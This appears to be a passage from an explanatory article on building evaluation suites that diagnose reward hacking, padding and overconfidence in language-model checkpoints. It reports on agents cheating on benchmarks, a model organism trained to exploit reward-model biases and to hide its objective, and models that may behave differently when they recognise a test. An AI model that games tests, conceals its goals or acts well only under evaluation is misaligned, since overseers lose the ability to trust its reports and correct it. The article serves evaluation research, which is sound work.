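The same benchmark also had an error in the opposite direction. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

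OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete program can pass. Weak tests were the problem human reviewers named most often for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

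Hidden tests that are too strict inflate the held-out gap, even for a model that doesn't reward hack, while tests that are too weak can hide the gap of a model that does. A tester can reduce the effect of both errors by comparing two checkpoints on the same tests. If strict tests add 10 points to the gap at both checkpoints and the measured gap rises from 12 points to 30, the true gap has still risen by 18.

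### Start with related checkpoints

The suite should therefore compare checkpoints of one model: the base model, the model after imitation training, the model after preference learning and the final model. They share an architecture and pretraining data, so a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints must come from the training between them or from chance. Developers with enough compute can also train two copies from the same checkpoint and change one thing, such as the length term in the reward. A difference between the copies is much better evidence about the effect of that change.

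The tester should keep the prompts, tools and sampling settings the same across checkpoints. This is awkward for a base model, which may continue a question instead of answering it. The tester can show every checkpoint the same few worked examples before each question, or use the imitation-trained model as the baseline for tests that need a conversation and the base model only for tests such as multiple-choice questions. The tester should also control for the chat template, since adding it can raise a model's confidence without any further training.

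Each checkpoint must also write its own answers, because a fixed set of old answers can't reveal habits that only the new checkpoint has. Lamparth and colleagues' proof about fixed audit sets also shows that scores on such a set can't certify that a correction worked. They recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.

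### Run the same tasks with the shortcut open and closed

In the open condition, the model can solve the task honestly or take a shortcut. The closed condition uses the same task but disables the shortcut. The closed score estimates capability, and the difference between the scores estimates how much the shortcut contributed. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a comparison of this kind by Scale AI, which found that models with web search were looking up benchmark answers. Blocking the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%.

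The tester has to decide in advance what counts as a shortcut. NIST's criterion is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. If a model takes a shortcut because it misread the rules, its score still does not measure the intended skill. NIST adds that leaving a loophole open makes comparisons unfair because it penalises models that keep to the intent of the task.

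NIST suggests putting clear rules in task prompts. This suits a test of capability but is less suitable for measuring how often a model cheats in ordinary use, where users seldom list every forbidden method. When Phan and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, GPT-6 Astra's cheating score fell from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. A suite should therefore state the rules plainly in the closed condition and use ordinary instructions in the open one. The tester should also run a few closed tasks with ordinary instructions to check whether the wording alone changes the capability score.

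Someone also has to read the agents' transcripts, because the score does not reveal shortcuts that failed or those that still led to a correct answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model as a monitor to search its transcripts, then reviews them by hand. AISI does not rely on the models' own accounts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked afterwards, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI checked its monitor against cases that people had found, but still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

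### Cross the answers to test the judge

Any judge in the suite needs its own test. The earlier tests of judges varied one feature of an answer at a time. A crossed design varies several features in every combination, so it also shows whether one feature makes another more persuasive.

The tester writes a right and a wrong answer to each of, say, 100 questions. Each answer then gets four versions: short and hedged, short and assured, long and hedged, and long and assured. People check that the long versions add words but no claims. The judge scores each question's eight versions separately. Because every question counts toward every average, easy and hard questions affect all the averages equally. The table shows invented averages on a ten-point scale.

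| | Short, hedged | Short, assured | Long, hedged | Long, assured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Wrong answer | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

On average, this judge scores right answers 2.2 points above wrong ones, so it looks reasonably competent. Tests of single features would show only modest biases, since making a short, hedged, wrong answer either longer or more assured raises its score by 1 point. If these gains simply added, making both changes would bring the score to 5.0, but the actual score is 7.0, the same as for a short, assured, right answer. A model trained against this judge could gain as much by padding a wrong answer and sounding sure of it as by correcting it.

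Some effects in such a table are legitimate. The extra point for assurance may be deserved in the top row, but assurance should lower the score in the bottom row. A developer can run the same test on the reward model used in training to see which habits training is likely to reinforce.

### Let the model decline to answer

To separate knowledge from guessing, the suite can include each question in two versions, one that requires an answer and one that allows "I don't know". The second version should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the incentive to abstain is the same for every checkpoint.

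Suppose two checkpoints each get 60 of 100 questions right when they have to answer them all. When they may abstain, the earlier one answers 70 questions and gets 52 right and 18 wrong, while the later one answers 95 and gets 59 right and 36 wrong. Counting only right answers when abstention is allowed would show a gain of 7 points. The equal scores under forced answering show that this gain doesn't come from greater knowledge. The later checkpoint gets more right because it abstains less, and it also makes twice as many errors.

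The tester should measure overconfidence with questions that offer no shortcut. If a coding agent fakes a solution and then claims to be 95% sure it is correct, the claim will count towards overconfidence, although the agent may be concealing what it did. The same act would then raise the scores for both reward hacking and overconfidence.

### Why one judge should not measure everything

Having one language model rate each answer for shortcuts, padding and overconfidence would be cheaper, but the model may mark an answer down on all three because of a single flaw. The faults will then seem to occur together even if they do not.

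Psychologists have the same problem when one questionnaire or one observer measures several traits. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for it with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure each trait by at least two methods and tabulate the correlations between all the results. Two measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with measures of other traits, including those made by the same method (discriminant validity).

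A simple case shows how a false correlation arises. Suppose verbosity and overconfidence are unrelated across a large set of models, and each has a variance of 1. The judge's rating of each fault is the true amount plus a general impression of the model, which also has a variance of 1 and is the same for both ratings. The correlation between the two ratings is then:

shared variance / total variance = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50

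Now suppose the tester also measures the faults directly, by counting excess words and by comparing confidence with accuracy. Each direct measure has its own random error, with a variance of 0.25. The full matrix is:

| | Judge: verbosity | Judge: overconfidence | Direct: verbosity | Direct: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: verbosity | 1 | | | |
| Judge: overconfidence | 0.50 | 1 | | |
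| Direct: verbosity | 0.63 | 0 | 1 | |
| Direct: overconfidence | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's ratings correlate fairly well with the direct measure of each fault (0.63), so they contain real information. But the correlation of 0.50 between the faults appears only when the same judge rates both. A tester with only the judge's ratings would have concluded that wordy models tend to be overconfident.

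A correlation between two faults can also be real, since one fault may cause the other or the same reward may encourage both. A real correlation should still appear between the judge's rating of one fault and the direct measure of the other.

Adding a second language model as a judge may not be enough, because two judges can share the same biases. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relied mainly on human ratings when it compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. Where it did use language models as judges, no judge rated a model from its own developer.

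The methods can also be different ways of asking. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which applies the matrix to language models, suggests testing the same ability with a direct question, a paraphrase and a question in another language. A model might explain a Bengali idiom well in English but fail when asked about it in Bengali. A high score in English would then be weak evidence of how well it understands such idioms in general.

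The matrix needs many models to be reliable. With 25, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75. A developer with four checkpoints can't estimate these correlations across checkpoints, but can calculate them across several hundred prompts within each checkpoint. Even a small suite needs to measure each fault with two methods that are unlikely to make the same mistake.

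| Fault | Two methods | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Held-out gap; search of the agent's log for a planted shortcut | A gap with a clean log suggests incomplete or overfitted programs. A shortcut with no gap suggests a copied right answer. |
| Verbosity | Excess over a short sufficient answer; human editing that removes words without losing content | The sufficient answer may be too short for some readers, or the editors may have kept irrelevant facts. |
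| Overconfidence | Stated confidence minus accuracy; willingness to answer when errors carry a known penalty | The model may state high numbers out of habit but still decline questions it is likely to get wrong. |

### Check the suite on models with a known fault

A suite that looks sensible can still give wrong diagnoses. One way to check is to run it on models that researchers have trained to have one fault. The suite should flag that fault and no other, and it should flag nothing in a copy of the original model that had the same amount of training on harmless data.

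One candidate test model for reward hacking is an open-source copy of a model that Anthropic built to exploit reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited the biases, but kept five biases out of this stage. The model came to exploit those five more often as well, so it had learned something more general than the individual exploits it was rewarded for. This makes it a better test than a model that repeats one trained exploit.

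A last stage of training taught the model not to reveal its objective. An automated interrogator could then almost never get the model to reveal it, even when the interrogator had been given the objective. But the model still exploited the biases as often as before. A suite that measures behaviour should therefore flag the model before and after this stage, while one that relies on asking the model would miss it afterwards.

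However, the model shows more than one fault. Its film recommendations and reminders to vote add irrelevant words, so a test for verbosity should flag them too. To check whether the suite can separate the two faults, a tester should use prompts that trigger biases with little effect on length, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places.

The "School of Reward Hacks" models are another candidate. They learned to game simple evaluation methods by imitating training examples, so they can show whether the suite detects hacking learned this way.

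For overconfidence, developers could use two models that Bereket and Leskovec trained with GRPO, one of them with a step of the algorithm left out. The two were almost equally accurate but very differently calibrated. For verbosity, developers could fine-tune a model on answers that an editor has padded without adding claims or changing how sure they sound. They would need to check that the model's accuracy and confidence stayed the same, because training on one habit can change another.

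Testing a suite on a handful of such models can show that it is bad, but not that it is good. A suite that raises no false alarms on ten clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer runs a suite on one model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. The suite has 300 coding tasks, each with visible tests and equivalent hidden tests, and 300 factual questions that offer no shortcut. The numbers are invented.

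| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests passed | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Hidden tests passed | 48% | 60% | +12 |
| Accuracy on questions | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Average stated confidence | 70% | 88% | +18 |
| Average answer length | 120 words | 180 words | +60 words |
| Separate claims per answer | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The coding results suggest both a real improvement and reward hacking. The model's pass rate on the hidden tests rose 12 points, which is the best available estimate of its gain in capability. Its pass rate on the visible tests rose 30 points, and the extra 18 points widened the held-out gap from 2 points to 20.

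To confirm this, the developer should repeat all the coding tasks with the shortcut blocked, so that the agent can see whether its program passes the visible tests but can't read or change them. If the visible score falls to about 60% and the hidden score stays at 60%, the shortcut explains the gap and the improvement is real. If the visible score stays at 80% and the hidden score at 60%, the programs probably overfit the visible tests in some other way. If the hidden score falls back to 48%, the apparent gain in capability also depended on a shortcut, perhaps one that reached the hidden tests.

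On the factual questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points before training and by 26 points after it. Accuracy hardly changed, so weaker knowledge can't explain the wider gap. The developer can confirm the diagnosis by asking the questions again with an option to abstain, scoring 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model that acts on its stated confidence of 88% will answer nearly everything. With 62% of answers right, it would score 0.62 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52 per question, which is worse than abstaining every time. If it abstains sensibly instead, the problem lies mainly in the confidence it states.

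The answers are 50% longer but make the same number of claims, which suggests padding. The developer should rerun the same prompts with a 120-word limit. If the new answers make the same claims and are just as accurate and clear, the other 60 words were unnecessary. If readers now find the answers hard to follow, the extra words included useful explanation that the claim count didn't measure. The developer should also record confidence in the rerun, since the length limit could change it.

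None of these results identifies the cause. The developer would next test the checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning to see whether the three changes began together. If answers started to lengthen 200 steps before the held-out gap appeared, the two probably have different causes, and a single change to the reward is unlikely to remove both.

### How far chance can move the results

For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about:

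1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An exploit rate of 5% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or about 2.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. The margin is larger for a difference between two checkpoints. If the measured rate falls from 5% to 3% after a correction, the 2-point drop has a margin of about 3.1 points, so chance could explain it. The developer would need about 740 tasks per checkpoint to bring that margin down to 2 points.

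In the worked example, the 12-point gain on the hidden tests has a margin of about 8, so the real improvement could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. The 2-point gain in accuracy is well within its margin. These calculations treat the two runs as separate samples. Comparing the checkpoints task by task usually gives a smaller margin, because both runs use the same easy and hard tasks.

Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. Suppose the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The effective number of runs is 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, and the margin on a 5% exploit rate grows to 5.8 points.

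A large suite will also produce false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is another reason to confirm a diagnosis with a fresh run before changing the training.

### Why a composite score misleads

Combining the results into one number can hide which faults a model has. Suppose the developer in the worked example retrains the model with a length penalty. Padding falls from 33% of the words to 13%, but confidence now exceeds accuracy by 46 points instead of 26. The average of the two figures is 29.5 both times, so a composite would show no change even though the model now has less padding and more overconfidence. The weights are also arbitrary, because there is no standard for how many points of padding are as bad as one point of overconfidence.

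Models with similar overall scores can also differ within a single fault. On CheatBench, Phan and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 46% and GPT-6 Astra 47%. Fable cheated in 90% of runs of a drawing competition and Astra in none. In tedious calculations that the agents had to do without code, Fable cheated in 43% of runs and Astra in all of them.

### When the model recognises the test

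Every measurement in the suite relies on the model behaving during the test as it would elsewhere. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, so a model may behave differently when tested.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 40% of the tests in a suite. Its measured exploit rate is 6%. If further training teaches it to recognise 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 2%, which looks like a successful correction even though the model still cheats just as often in ordinary use. Recognising tests could also distort the measures of overconfidence and verbosity, if the model hedged more carefully or wrote more concisely when it expected a grader. It could lower a capability score too, if the model held back.

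Looking for remarks about being tested is only a partial check, because an agent can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test cheated somewhat more often than those that did not, which is some evidence against the idea that awareness always suppresses cheating. But harder or stranger tasks may cause both suspicion and cheating.

Monitoring ordinary use provides a comparison that the suite can't. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found Sol misbehaving while monitoring its own internal use, and had passed on those incidents. METR would find it harder to interpret much less misbehaviour in a future model, because the model might have become better behaved or better at avoiding detection. It says that telling these apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers do not get in a traditional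 pre-release evaluation.
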